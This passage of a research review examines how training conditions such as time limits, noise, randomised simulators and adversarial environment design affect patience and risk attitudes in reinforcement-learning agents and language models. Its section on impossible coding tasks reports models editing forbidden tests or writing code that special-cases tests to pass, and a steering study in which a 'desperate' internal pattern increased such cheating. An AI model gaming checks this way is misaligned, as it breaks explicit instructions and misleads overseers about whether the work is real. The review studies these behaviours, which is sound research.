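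Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration can arise from reward alone if tasks repeat and the agent can remember earlier episodes. When they reduced the agent's memory to a quarter, its score in the grid world fell from 0.67 to 0.12.

The table exaggerates how much repetition affects exploration. An agent that explored equally in every condition would still score higher when tasks last longer, because it would have more time to use what it found. The score for Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method that doesn't depend on training, also fell from 0.61 to −0.07 in the bandit as tasks became shorter.

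In a separate test, Rentschler and Roberts made the agent short-sighted by setting the discount factor between episodes to 0, so that training gave it no credit for rewards in later episodes. The score in the grid world fell from 0.67 to 0.41, but the bandit score hardly changed. They suggest that the agent still tries different arms by accident, because its value estimates vary haphazardly when it has little experience. Short-sightedness reduced performance mainly where useful information took several steps to gather. None of these tests moved an agent trained on short-lived tasks to long-lived ones, so they don't show whether a reluctance to explore would last.

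### Training environments that favour or oppose the agent

Ordinary meta-training rewards a high average return, so it should produce risk-neutral agents. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, showed how to produce other attitudes by changing the agent's luck. Their agents chose between two urns of ten marbles, with green marbles worth 1, red ones −1 and white ones 0. In training, one urn held marbles of a single colour and the other held a random mixture. The researchers multiplied the chance of each outcome by

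e^(βV)

and rescaled the chances so that they added up to 1. V is the value the agent gives to the outcome, so a positive β makes good outcomes more likely than the urn's contents imply, and a negative β makes them less likely.

Suppose β is −1 and V equals the marble's reward. An urn with five green and five red marbles should pay 0 on average but pays −0.76 in training. One with seven green and three red should pay 0.4 but pays −0.52. An urn of ten green marbles still pays 1 because its outcome is certain, so the agent learns to be wary only of mixed urns.

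Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested the agents on a choice between an urn of white marbles, worth exactly 0, and a mixed one. Agents trained with a β of −1 took the white urn most of the time, and agents trained with higher values of β were more risk-seeking. Agents trained with a β of 0 were close to risk-neutral even though their training had included the same noisy urns, so noise alone had not given them a strong attitude to risk.

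In one version of the test, the agents could see the contents of both urns and made only one choice, so they knew the odds and couldn't learn anything useful from choosing. This makes their choices unusually direct evidence of a lasting attitude to risk. But an agent trained with a negative β may avoid mixed urns because it expects bad luck, rather than because it dislikes variability. While its weights are frozen, it would make the same choices in either case. The environment was also harsh in an unusual way, because gambles gave lower rewards than their visible odds implied. Lowering every reward by 1 would instead have made both urns worse by the same amount.

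The researchers also studied ambiguity, which means not knowing the odds or payoffs. They trained 20 agents on red, green and white marbles, then showed them marbles of a new colour. The more new marbles an urn held, the more the agents' value estimates differed. The researchers then trained copies of another agent, which saw only the average and spread of those estimates, on urns that also contained blue marbles. Blue marbles were worth −1 for some copies and up to 2 for others.

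In the test, these agents saw yellow marbles for the first time. Those that had lost reward on blue marbles avoided urns with many yellow ones, while those that had gained from blue marbles preferred those urns. Similarly, in a grid world, agents with bad experiences picked up fewer marbles of an unfamiliar colour. They also collected slightly fewer of the good green marbles, because avoiding so many others made them harder to reach.

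Bad surprises in training made the agents more cautious, not more inclined to gamble, and this caution lasted and extended to things they had never seen. However, the researchers designed the agents to generalise in this way. In the urn tests, the agent making the decisions couldn't see colours, so it couldn't learn that blue in particular was bad. An ordinary network might learn that and show no caution towards yellow.

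### Inherited learning rates

Dispositions can also pass between generations. In *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023) evolved the learning rate of agents that predicted the value of food from its ingredients. The ingredients' values differed between two environments, and the world switched between them at random. The best tenth of each generation survived, and mutated copies of them replaced the rest. Each agent began life expecting the ingredients to have their average values across the two environments.

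Agents evolved faster learning when the environments differed more and slower learning when food values were noisier. When the environments were similar and the noise was high, the agents did better by not learning, as Lange and Sprekeler's networks did, and their learning rate fell to about zero.

As switches became more frequent, the evolved learning rate first rose, then fell, and eventually reached zero. The Kalman filter doesn't predict this decline because it assumes that the true value can drift ever further from an old estimate. With only two environments, an agent whose estimate stays at their average is never very far off, and it can do no better when switches come too fast to follow. More volatility therefore leads to faster adaptation only up to a point in a world that keeps returning to the same few states.

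In agents that also had to move around to find food, the learning rate again rose with the difference between environments. It fell as the environments switched more often, without rising first. Giannakakis and colleagues say they need more data before drawing firm conclusions about these agents. Each agent kept its evolved learning rate for life, but the experiments tested these rates only in the environment where they had evolved.

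### Inherited rewards

In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024), each agent was born with a fixed reward for eating and a fixed reward or penalty for moving, and used reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as it could. Food supplied energy and movement used it up. Agents with more energy lived longer and had more offspring, which inherited their parents' rewards with slight mutations.

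The researchers varied the density of food by changing the size of the world. They also placed the food around the centre, or moved the place where it appeared from corner to corner.

| Environment | Average lifetime in steps | Food eaten per 1,000 steps | Evolved rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with dense food | 120,668 | 4.5 | Little change |
| Standard | 6,310 | 1.0 | Food strongly positive, movement either strongly positive or slightly negative |
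| Large, with scarce food | 5,718 | 0.8 | Like the standard one, with slightly lower rewards for movement |
| Food around the centre | 74,318 | 3.9 | Almost no change |
| Food that moves between corners | 6,794 | 0.96 | Food positive, movement mostly negative |

Scarce food and moving food both shifted rewards towards saving energy. Movement became mostly unrewarding in all five runs with moving food, although this condition might have been expected to favour restless agents. Where food was plentiful, selection was too weak to shape the rewards much. Conditions only slightly harsher than standard could wipe out the population. When agents used twice as much energy just to stay alive, nine out of ten populations died out.

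Evolved rewards didn't always match what was good for the agents. When some of the food was poisonous and cost energy, in most runs agents still evolved a positive reward for eating it, though smaller than for normal food. When some of the food was merely poor, the reward for eating it was negative in some runs and positive in others, even though it always supplied energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a dislike of poor food may help agents concentrate on better food. The dangers of a harsh environment therefore don't always predict which preferences agents inherit.

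These tastes lasted for life, but neither patience nor attitude to risk could evolve directly. Every agent had the same discount factor, a γ of 0.999. The reward for food was proportional to the amount eaten, so agents had no built-in reason to prefer either a variable or a steady supply. A test of the popular prediction would have to let mutations change γ and the curvature of the reward for food, then move the evolved agents to a safe environment.

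## Time and risk preferences in language models trained by reinforcement

Before reinforcement training, a language model is trained to predict human writing, which includes accounts of people saving and gambling. Any preference it shows for quick or risky rewards could therefore come from that text rather than from the rewards it received in reinforcement training.

### One reward at the end

*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training objective. The model reads a prompt x, writes a response y and receives one reward r(x, y) for the whole response. Training maximises the average reward, E[r(x, y)]. In mathematics and coding, the reward is often 1 if an automatic check accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. This objective has no discount factor, so a correct answer receives the same reward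 after 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) as after 100.

A token limit adds a deadline. Suppose a quick method solves 40% of problems, while a careful one would solve 70% but runs past the limit half of the time, whether or not it would have succeeded. The careful method then solves 35%, so training should favour the quick one. A developer can also subtract a penalty for length. If the penalty is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, writing 4,000 more tokens is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points.

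GRPO, a training method that scores each attempt relative to its group, subtracts the group's average reward and, in its original form, divides by the group's standard deviation. Halving every reward, or lowering them all by the same amount, therefore doesn't change what the model learns. A low success rate does reduce learning, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, this will happen in 85% of groups of 16 attempts.

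Right-or-wrong rewards also leave little room for risk preferences in the strict sense, because two responses with the same average reward always have the same variability.

For a language model, training is harsh when successes are few, limits are tight or tasks have no honest solution. It is unpredictable when the grader makes random mistakes (noise) or changes its standards (volatility).

### Patience on a questionnaire

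In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. They fitted a hyperbolic curve to the answers and compared the results with published figures for people.

| Who answered | Fitted k, per day | Value today of $100 in 100 days |
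|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $86 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $80 |
| People in a control group | 0.013 | $43 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $29 |

The models looked far more patient than people on the questionnaire, but Qwen3-4B looked much less patient when the researchers varied the later sum to find the point at which each model switched between the sooner and later payments. Its average discount rate (k) was then 0.076, thirty times its questionnaire result. When it had to reason in writing first, the researchers found a switching point for only 10 of the 27 questions, down from 26. In one of the other 17, it still preferred $31 today to $620 in a week.

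The written reasoning did not reliably predict the choice. While playing a heroin patient, the model wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose to wait. Qwen3-8B, reasoning in the same role, chose to wait in 22 of the 27 original questions and wrote about self-control and recovery. Real heroin patients are less willing to wait than other people, so Qwen3-8B seems to have drawn on stories about addiction treatment.

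In a second test, 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some prompts specified when the outcome would count. If that was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 would arrive in time, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 always chose it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model the researchers studied most closely, chose the later sum about half the time because it nearly always picked whichever option was listed first.

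The order of the options also mattered when there was no deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year sum in 94% of cases when the prompt listed it second, but in only 17% when it was listed first. A tester who used only one order would have called this model far-sighted or short-sighted depending on which order they used. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year sum more than 90% of the time in either order, which is much better evidence of a preference.

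Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 by altering its internal activity. They found a direction in that activity that distinguished long-term from short-term answers, then pushed the activity along it. At the best setting, this multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Stronger pushes degraded the model's writing. The model therefore has an internal feature that affects how it chooses between the short and long term, but the experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement training put it there.

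### When no discount curve fits

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models' choices follow any regular pattern of discounting. They offered sums at delays of up to 180 days and fitted the chance of choosing the later one as

P(later) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)))

where d is the delay and r is the extra payment for waiting, as a share of the smaller sum. For anyone who discounts, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so a longer wait requires a larger premium.

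Most of the models did not show this pattern. Qwen3-4B even required a smaller premium for longer delays, like someone who wants 30% extra to wait one month but only 20% to wait three. Qwen3-8B followed the expected pattern most clearly, whether or not it reasoned first. But when it answered without written reasoning, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found switching points for only 8 of its 27 questions. A model's average choices can look orderly even if its answers to individual questions are erratic.

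One fitted number is therefore not enough to call a model short-sighted. Its answers should at least stay the same when the options are reordered, and it should require larger premiums for longer delays. Even then, the model may only be describing what people would choose. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a model identified the test as a measure of impatience and attributed its answers to its knowledge of human discounting. Such explanations are weak evidence, because Qwen3's reasoning often contradicted its answers, but this one is plausible.

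These tests also use hypothetical money, which the model doesn't have to wait for. In training, delay means more tokens or more steps. A closer test of short-sightedness would let an agent submit partial work for a small reward or keep working for a larger one.

### Risk attitudes before and after training

Models give more orderly answers about risk, at least when they reason first. Tak and colleagues offered models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble whose average payoff was up to 15% higher or lower. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-4B was close to risk-neutral, switching sharply from the sure sum to the gamble when the gamble's average payoff passed the sure sum. The choices of models that did not reason often depended little on the averages. A prompt telling Qwen3-4B to feel fear made it refuse almost every gamble, while one about anger made it accept some that paid less on average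 than the sure sum.

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. On a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, the score fell from 27.8 to 25.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 26.9 to 22.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. All four scores count as average. Prompts had much larger effects: the trained Llama model scored 42.2 when told to be aggressive and 14.7 when told to be cautious. Instruction training combines several methods, so the small declines can't be attributed to reinforcement learning.

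Training aimed directly at risk attitudes can change them substantially. Wang and colleagues generated choices between lotteries from a chosen utility function, then trained models to prefer the same options. One extremely risk-seeking function valued an even chance of 4 or 16 at about 14.3, well above the average payoff of 10. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched this function's preferences on 98% of new lotteries. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt instead of training the models did not help.

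The new attitude was lasting but narrow. It carried over to lotteries with four options and to questions about financial risk, but had much less effect on questions about health, ethics or social life. Changing a model's internal activity directly may have broader effects, as *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports shifts that transferred to quite different tasks. Targeted training sometimes has only a small effect. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025), training the OLMo model towards a risk-seeking profile moved one fitted parameter only from 0.996 to 1.007.

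A designer can also build caution into the objective. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to improve its worst outcomes instead of its average. If the objective counts only the worst half of outcomes, an even chance of 0 or 2 is worth 0, while a sure 1 is worth 1. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model to adopt the level of caution the user specifies. In all of this work, researchers trained directly for the attitude they wanted, so the results show that training can change risk attitudes but not that harsh conditions do so.

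### Learning to guess

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that ordinary reward training changes behaviour under uncertainty. Shi, Zhao and Song trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0. Guessing therefore earned more on average than admitting ignorance whenever the guess had any chance of being right.

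After training, the models almost stopped responding "I don't know", even when a question had no answer. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" on those problems.

| Model | Declined unanswerable mathematics: standard training, then with the 10% | Declined unanswerable factual questions: standard training, then with the 10% |
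|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 81% | 1%, 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 9%, 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 1%, 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 4% | 16%, 35% |

Both habits lasted beyond training and extended to factual questions, although all the training problems were mathematical. The remedy barely worked for the smallest model. It also reduced accuracy on answerable problems, mostly by 5 percentage points or less, but by up to 10 on one test.

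The reward gave the model no reason to be careful, so always guessing is not necessarily a sign of recklessness. If a wrong answer had lost it a point, a risk-neutral model would have guessed only when it was more than 50% likely to be right. As with the agents that could lose no more than their budget, the objective left out the harm caused by failure, in this case to the user who believes a wrong answer.

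### When the grader makes mistakes

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a noisy grader by how often it rejects correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Subtracting both rates from 1 gives J. If a grader rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, a correct answer earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2, so J is the difference, 0.5. As long as J is above zero and the errors are random, correct answers still earn more on average, so the noise slows learning but doesn't change the best policy. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results that fit this prediction across several kinds of noise and model families.

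How much noise training can tolerate depends on the model and the subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained models on 2,048 problems, some with wrong answer keys. In most settings, corrupting up to 30% of the keys did little harm. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70% corrupted, but both Qwen and Llama did worse on graph problems at 50%. Llama learned wrong keys almost as quickly as right ones, apparently by memorising them. A wrong key rewards the same wrong answer each time, so a model that sees the problem repeatedly can learn the mistake.

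*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, reporting that performance fell by up to 11.4% as the share of wrong data rose. On hard problems, a model trained entirely on wrong data was less likely to find a correct answer in several attempts than the untrained one. Rewarding only the correct format worked better.

Noisy training also made responses shorter. The paper interprets this as weaker reasoning, which seems more likely than impatience because a wrong answer key doesn't make a long response less valuable than a short one. Neither accuracy nor response length can show whether a model has become less patient or more risk-seeking.

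### Rewarding the best of several attempts

An objective that counts only the best of several attempts favours variability, as does learning only from the best of a group. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a policy that scores 0 or 10 with equal odds. The better of two attempts averages 7.5, so this policy beats one that always scores 6.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the same kind of objective favours varied answers to each question. A model that always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest succeeds on 50%, however many attempts it gets. A model that solves every question half of the time succeeds on 75% with two attempts. Zhang and colleagues show that the objective multiplies the weight of a correct answer by

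k(1 − w)^(k−1)

where k is the number of attempts and w is the chance that one attempt succeeds. With ten attempts, a correct answer gets a weight of about 9.1 if w is 1% and 0.02 if w is 50%. Training therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also finds that this kind of reward makes models explore more varied answers.

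Jiang and colleagues use a smoother objective, which values a response's possible rewards at

(1/β) log E[e^(βr)]

A β near zero gives the ordinary average, and a larger β gives more weight to the highest rewards. With a β of 1, an even chance of a reward of 0 or 2 is worth 1.43, which is more than a guaranteed reward of 1.

One test of this objective used a choice among 100 arms with fixed rewards. The best arm paid 1, but the agent began with a strong preference for one that paid 0.6. It stayed near that arm with a β of 0 and found the best one with a β of 4 or more. None of the arms was a gamble, so the risk-seeking objective helped by making the agent explore. On mathematics problems, the objective raised the chance of at least one success in several attempts without reducing accuracy on a single attempt. Neither test measured whether such training would also make a model choose gambles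 with stated odds.

### Tasks with no honest solution

The harshest task is one that an honest agent can't complete. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such tasks by changing the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. A program that followed the instructions would fail, so any pass meant the model had cheated. Some models edited the tests, although the prompt forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

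GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks that involved repairing real software projects when one test had a wrong expected result, and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated in only 2.9% of short programming problems with one wrong expected result. Small changes to the set-up had a large effect on how often GPT-5 cheated in tasks with contradictory tests. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, and newer models may behave differently.

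| Change | Type of task | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions about faulty tests | Short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions about faulty tests | Software projects | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and ask for a human | Software projects | 54% | 9% |

This resembles the desperation threshold in people. An honest attempt is certain to fail, so cheating cannot lower a model's chance of passing. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, which suggests that failed attempts also made models more likely to cheat. But more submissions also give a model more chances to find a cheat that works, which could raise the rate even if the model is no more inclined to cheat.

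Desperation is a less convincing explanation for how the models responded to the option to stop. Stopping ended the task without a pass, so a model intent on passing should have ignored the option. GPT-5 and o3 usually stopped cheating when they had it, though Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. For the OpenAI models, much of the cheating seems to have come from unclear instructions and the lack of an acceptable way to give up. The cheating also wasn't risk-seeking in the strict sense, because the models faced no penalty for it. A test of risk taking would have to vary the chance of getting caught and the penalty.

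This behaviour may also come from human writing. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with 171 different emotions, and identified the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. The pattern for "desperate" made words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely. Strengthening it made the model cheat more often to pass tests, and strengthening "calm" made it cheat less, as The Decoder reported. Sometimes the model cheated without any sign of desperation in what it wrote.

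Sofroniew and colleagues stress that these patterns do not imply that the model feels anything. It may have learned from human writing that desperate people break rules, and so break them itself in situations that resemble desperation. If so, it could act like someone below a desperation threshold without having trained under scarcity. However, artificially strengthening a pattern shows that it can cause cheating, but not how much cheating it causes under normal conditions. Different kinds of hardship could also have opposite effects, since fear made Qwen3-4B avoid gambles.

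### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained copies of one language model under different levels of harshness or unpredictability and compared their patience and attitude to risk. The tests of patience used finished models. The studies of noisy graders measured how well models learned, and *ImpossibleBench* measured cheating without training any models on impossible tasks. The effect of a grader whose standards keep changing is also unknown. A direct test would change one condition at a time, such as the token limit, the success rate or the grader's errors. It would measure each copy's patience and attitude to risk before and after training, using choices unlike the training tasks and presenting the options in both orders.

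## Choices in the design of training environments

Developers usually consider speed and cost when they decide how episodes end and where to include randomness. Several of these decisions also affect how patient or cautious the agent becomes, and some of the unwanted effects are easy to avoid.

### Time limits

Many developers stop every episode after a fixed number of steps, even if the task has no deadline, because frequent restarts show the agent a wider range of situations. Whether this makes the agent short-sighted depends on how the learning algorithm handles the last step. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, compare two update targets for a step that earns a reward r, leads to a state s′ and happens to be the last before the cut-off:

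y = r, if the agent treats the cut-off as a real ending

y = r + γV(s′), if the agent carries value past the cut-off

Here V(s′) is the agent's estimate of the reward it could still have earned from s′. The first target always applies to a real ending, such as a fall.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it walks, its discount factor γ is 0.99, and every episode stops after 50 steps. Walking indefinitely is worth 100. If the robot can't see the clock and treats the cut-off as a real ending, each step appears to carry about a 2% chance of ending all future reward. Its estimate of the value of walking then drops to about 34.

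Pardo and colleagues show the resulting impatience in a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move cost 1, and training episodes lasted three steps. The agent that treated the cut-off as the end of the task headed for the nearer goal, even from squares where it had too little time to get there. The agent that also counted the rewards it expected after the cut-off always headed for the 50. This fix takes only a small change to the code, and with it a simulated one-legged robot trained in 200-step episodes kept hopping for at least a million steps.

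If the real task has a deadline, the agent should see how much time is left. In another of these environments, a driver has to reach an exit nine places ahead in a slow queue. Staying in the queue moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time, but 10% of the time it causes a crash that ends the episode. When the driver is one place from the exit with one step left, it should overtake, because that gives an 80% chance of getting out instead of 50%. With two steps left, it should stay in the queue first and overtake only if the car doesn't move, which gives a 90% chance of getting out, compared with 88% if it overtakes first. An agent that could see the time left learned to adjust its choices accordingly. Agents that couldn't see it settled on various fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves.

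Letting an agent see a clock causes problems when the time limit exists only in training. The one-legged robot, trained with a clock in 300-step episodes, learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This gained some distance and the fall no longer counted, but the same habit would be bad for a robot that had to keep going.

The length of the limit also affects how well the agent learns. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the limit strongly affected how often an untrained agent reached its goal by chance, and agents that did so more often later performed better. The paper recommends tuning the limit like any other setting of the learning method.

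For agents that learn within a lifetime, varying the lifetime's length gives some protection against the habit that agents acquired from short lifetimes in Lange and Sprekeler's grid world. If the earlier example's lives of 10 and 100 steps are equally common and the agent can't tell which it has, looking for the large reward earns 22.5 on average and taking the small one earns 11. The agent should therefore explore, even though it will earn nothing in short lives. Reinke (2020), in *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this compromise with agents that learn under several discount factors at once and can adapt to a new time limit without retraining.

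Lange and Sprekeler point out that robot builders have a reason to prefer short lifetimes, because a robot that adapts quickly is less likely to damage itself. But a robot trained with short lifetimes also learns to explore too little to find the best policy.

### Where to put danger and chance

The table compares the main ways of adding danger or chance to an environment.

| Choice | Patience | Risk taking | Main cost |
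|---|---|---|---|
| A hazard the agent can't influence | Falls | Little change, unless the agent is close to ruin | Little data on later steps |
| Termination the agent can avoid | Rises if surviving is worth more than quick gains | Falls | The agent may protect itself instead of doing the task |
| Noise in rewards | No change in the best policy | Falls in fast learners | Slower learning |
| Noise in transitions | Falls if distant rewards take longer to reach | No consistent change | A less accurate model |
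| Random grader errors | Unknown | Unknown | Slower learning, and the model may memorise repeated mistakes |
| Volatility | Unknown in artificial agents | Falls in fast learners | The agent may later mistake noise for change |
| Differences between tasks | Rises if tasks last long enough to repay exploration | More exploration, but no taste for gambling | More training data |

When the one-legged robot had no clock and a γ of 1, it learned to protect itself excessively, standing still to collect the small bonus for staying upright.

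Designers also choose whether to show an agent its budget, and hiding it can make the agent gamble when the safe option is better. In the last round of the coin game, an agent with a budget of 2 should flip for an average gain of 4, because it could win 10 but lose only 2. An agent with a budget of 20 should take the sure 1. If the two budgets are equally common and the agent can't see which it has, flipping gains 2 on average, so it should flip every time, even when its budget is 20. Showing the budget limits the gambling to agents with small budgets, but a bigger penalty won't stop those agents from gambling when they have almost nothing left to lose.

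Developers may also shorten the planning horizon to save computation. Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that the agent may then plan over fewer rounds than the person it works for cares about. When the budget is low, that mismatch alone can make a careful agent risk-seeking.

### Randomising the simulator

Engineers who train robots in simulation often use domain randomisation, which changes settings such as friction, mass or lighting from one episode to the next. They hope that the real world will fall within the range the robot has practised on. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) traces the visual version to 2017, when a system trained only on synthetic images with random textures and lighting located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Later versions widened the ranges automatically as the robot improved, and one trained a robot hand to handle a real Rubik's Cube.

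Randomisation can make a risk-neutral agent cautious. Suppose a car earns 10 for taking a bend fast on a dry road, −20 for taking it fast on an icy road, and 6 for taking it slowly on either. If 5% of roads are icy, driving fast earns 8.5 on average. If the designer makes half of the training roads icy, driving fast earns −5 on average, so a car that can't detect the ice should always drive slowly. It would keep driving slowly on dry roads after training.

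*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern with model racing cars. The researchers multiplied the simulator's settings by random factors with a standard deviation of up to 10%, then tested each policy over 20 laps. More variation in tyre grip led to slower laps and less driving off the track. Varying every setting at once led to slower laps and more driving off the track than varying grip alone. The policy had no memory, so it couldn't work out which version of the car it was driving, and Czechmanowski and colleagues attribute its caution to this. If they are right, a policy with memory could drive carefully for a moment, judge the grip and speed up. Their best policy still beat an expert human driver by 0.286 seconds on a real 17-metre track, so some randomisation is compatible with speed.

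Training with too little variation can harm performance more than training with too much. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid robot missed its target forward speed by 0.20 metres per second after training with a moderate range of settings, 0.27 with a wide range and 0.35 with a narrow one. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) likewise reports that training without variation led to low success rates in altered simulations and on real robots. Every kind of variation helped, particularly changes in camera position and table height.

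*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises engineers to measure the real robot as accurately as practical, then randomise only what remains uncertain. It also warns against implausible combinations of settings, which can teach the robot to ignore differences that matter.

None of these results suggests impatience. Slowing down for a bend gives up immediate progress to avoid a later loss, which is, if anything, far-sighted.

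### Adversaries and automatic environment design

In robust adversarial training, a second learner controls the disturbances and tries to make the agent fail. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) credits one such method with helping agents cope with unfamiliar masses and friction. But an adversary without limits can make the task impossible. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues let an adversary push the joints of a simulated hopping robot and raised the adversary's strength over 300 rounds of training. Once the adversary reached full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

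Dennis and colleagues show that each way of choosing environments implies a rule for dealing with uncertainty. An agent trained in environments chosen by an adversary learns to maximise its worst outcome. If one policy always earns 0 and another earns 100 in one environment and −1 in a second, the agent gives up the possible 100 to avoid losing 1. An agent trained with domain randomisation learns to maximise its average outcome. If one policy earns 75 in all five environments and another earns 100 in four and 0 in the fifth, the agent prefers the second, which averages 80 despite sometimes failing.

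Their own method, PAIRED, aims to minimise the agent's greatest regret, which is the gap between what it earned and the best it could have earned in the same environment. In the first example, the policy that always earns 0 has a greatest regret of 100, while the other policy has a greatest regret of 1, so this rule selects the other policy despite its small loss. In the second, the steady policy has a greatest regret of 25 and the others have 100, so the rule selects the steady one. The rule can therefore look bold or cautious, depending on the case.

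PAIRED estimates regret with a second agent. The adversary builds a maze, both agents try it several times, and the adversary's reward is the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average. An impossible maze gives the adversary no reward, because both agents score zero. An agent that reaches the goal in M steps, with a limit of T, scores 1 − 0.9M/T. With a limit of 250 steps, the second agent scores 0.91 if it needs 25 steps and 0.28 if it needs 200. The adversary therefore gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the first agent can't yet solve, and the mazes become harder as the first agent improves.

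| Training | Solved a labyrinth | Solved a complex maze |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |
| Adversary that minimises reward | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

Later work has mostly tried to identify useful environments more reliably. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that PAIRED can miss environments that are hard but possible, because both agents fail at first, so the estimated regret is zero. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) found that learning stalls once the agent can't reduce its greatest regret, even if it could still improve in other environments. Their method lets it keep learning. A simpler score is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This score is highest when the agent succeeds half of the time. According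 to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), common estimates of regret match this score poorly, and choosing environments by the score directly often works better.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose a better estimate of regret, with an advantage that grows as environments get larger. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, reduce the number of trial runs the agent needs by replacing some of them with synthetic data.

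This research measures whether agents succeed in unfamiliar environments. A success rate can't show whether an agent has become impatient or dislikes variability, so the evidence supports only the claim that these agents are more robust.

### When training teaches the wrong odds

A programme that selects hard environments can also give the agent false beliefs about how likely chance events are. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that this matters when the agent can't infer the selected feature from what it has seen. For example, training on extra icy roads does no harm if the agent can see the ice, because it can slow down only where it sees ice. But when the ice is invisible, the agent has to rely on how common ice was in training.

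They tested this with simulated cars on roads with invisible ice, which was rare on most realistic roads. The programme, which seeks out difficulty, chose too little ice, apparently because fast, ice-free tracks offered more reward and therefore more room for regret. One might have expected it to choose too much ice and make the cars timid.

| Training | Score on realistic roads | Score with 40% ice |
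|---|---|---|
| Random tracks, realistic ice | 581 | 95 |
| Programme selects tracks and ice | 543 | 43 |
| Programme selects tracks, realistic ice | 618 | 75 |
| Programme selects both, with corrected odds | 616 | 195 |

The correction in the last row lets the programme send the car to icy places, but before each learning update it redraws the hidden ice using the real odds of ice, given what the car has experienced so far. The car gets plenty of practice on ice without learning to overestimate how common ice is. The method requires a simulator that can return to any earlier state and a designer who knows the real odds.

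### How much harshness is worth having?

The last two rows give good reasons to include some harsh episodes. Both groups of cars did equally well on realistic roads, but those with extra practice on ice did much better when ice was common. An agent trained only in safe, stable settings may also be too optimistic, and so wait for rewards that never come.

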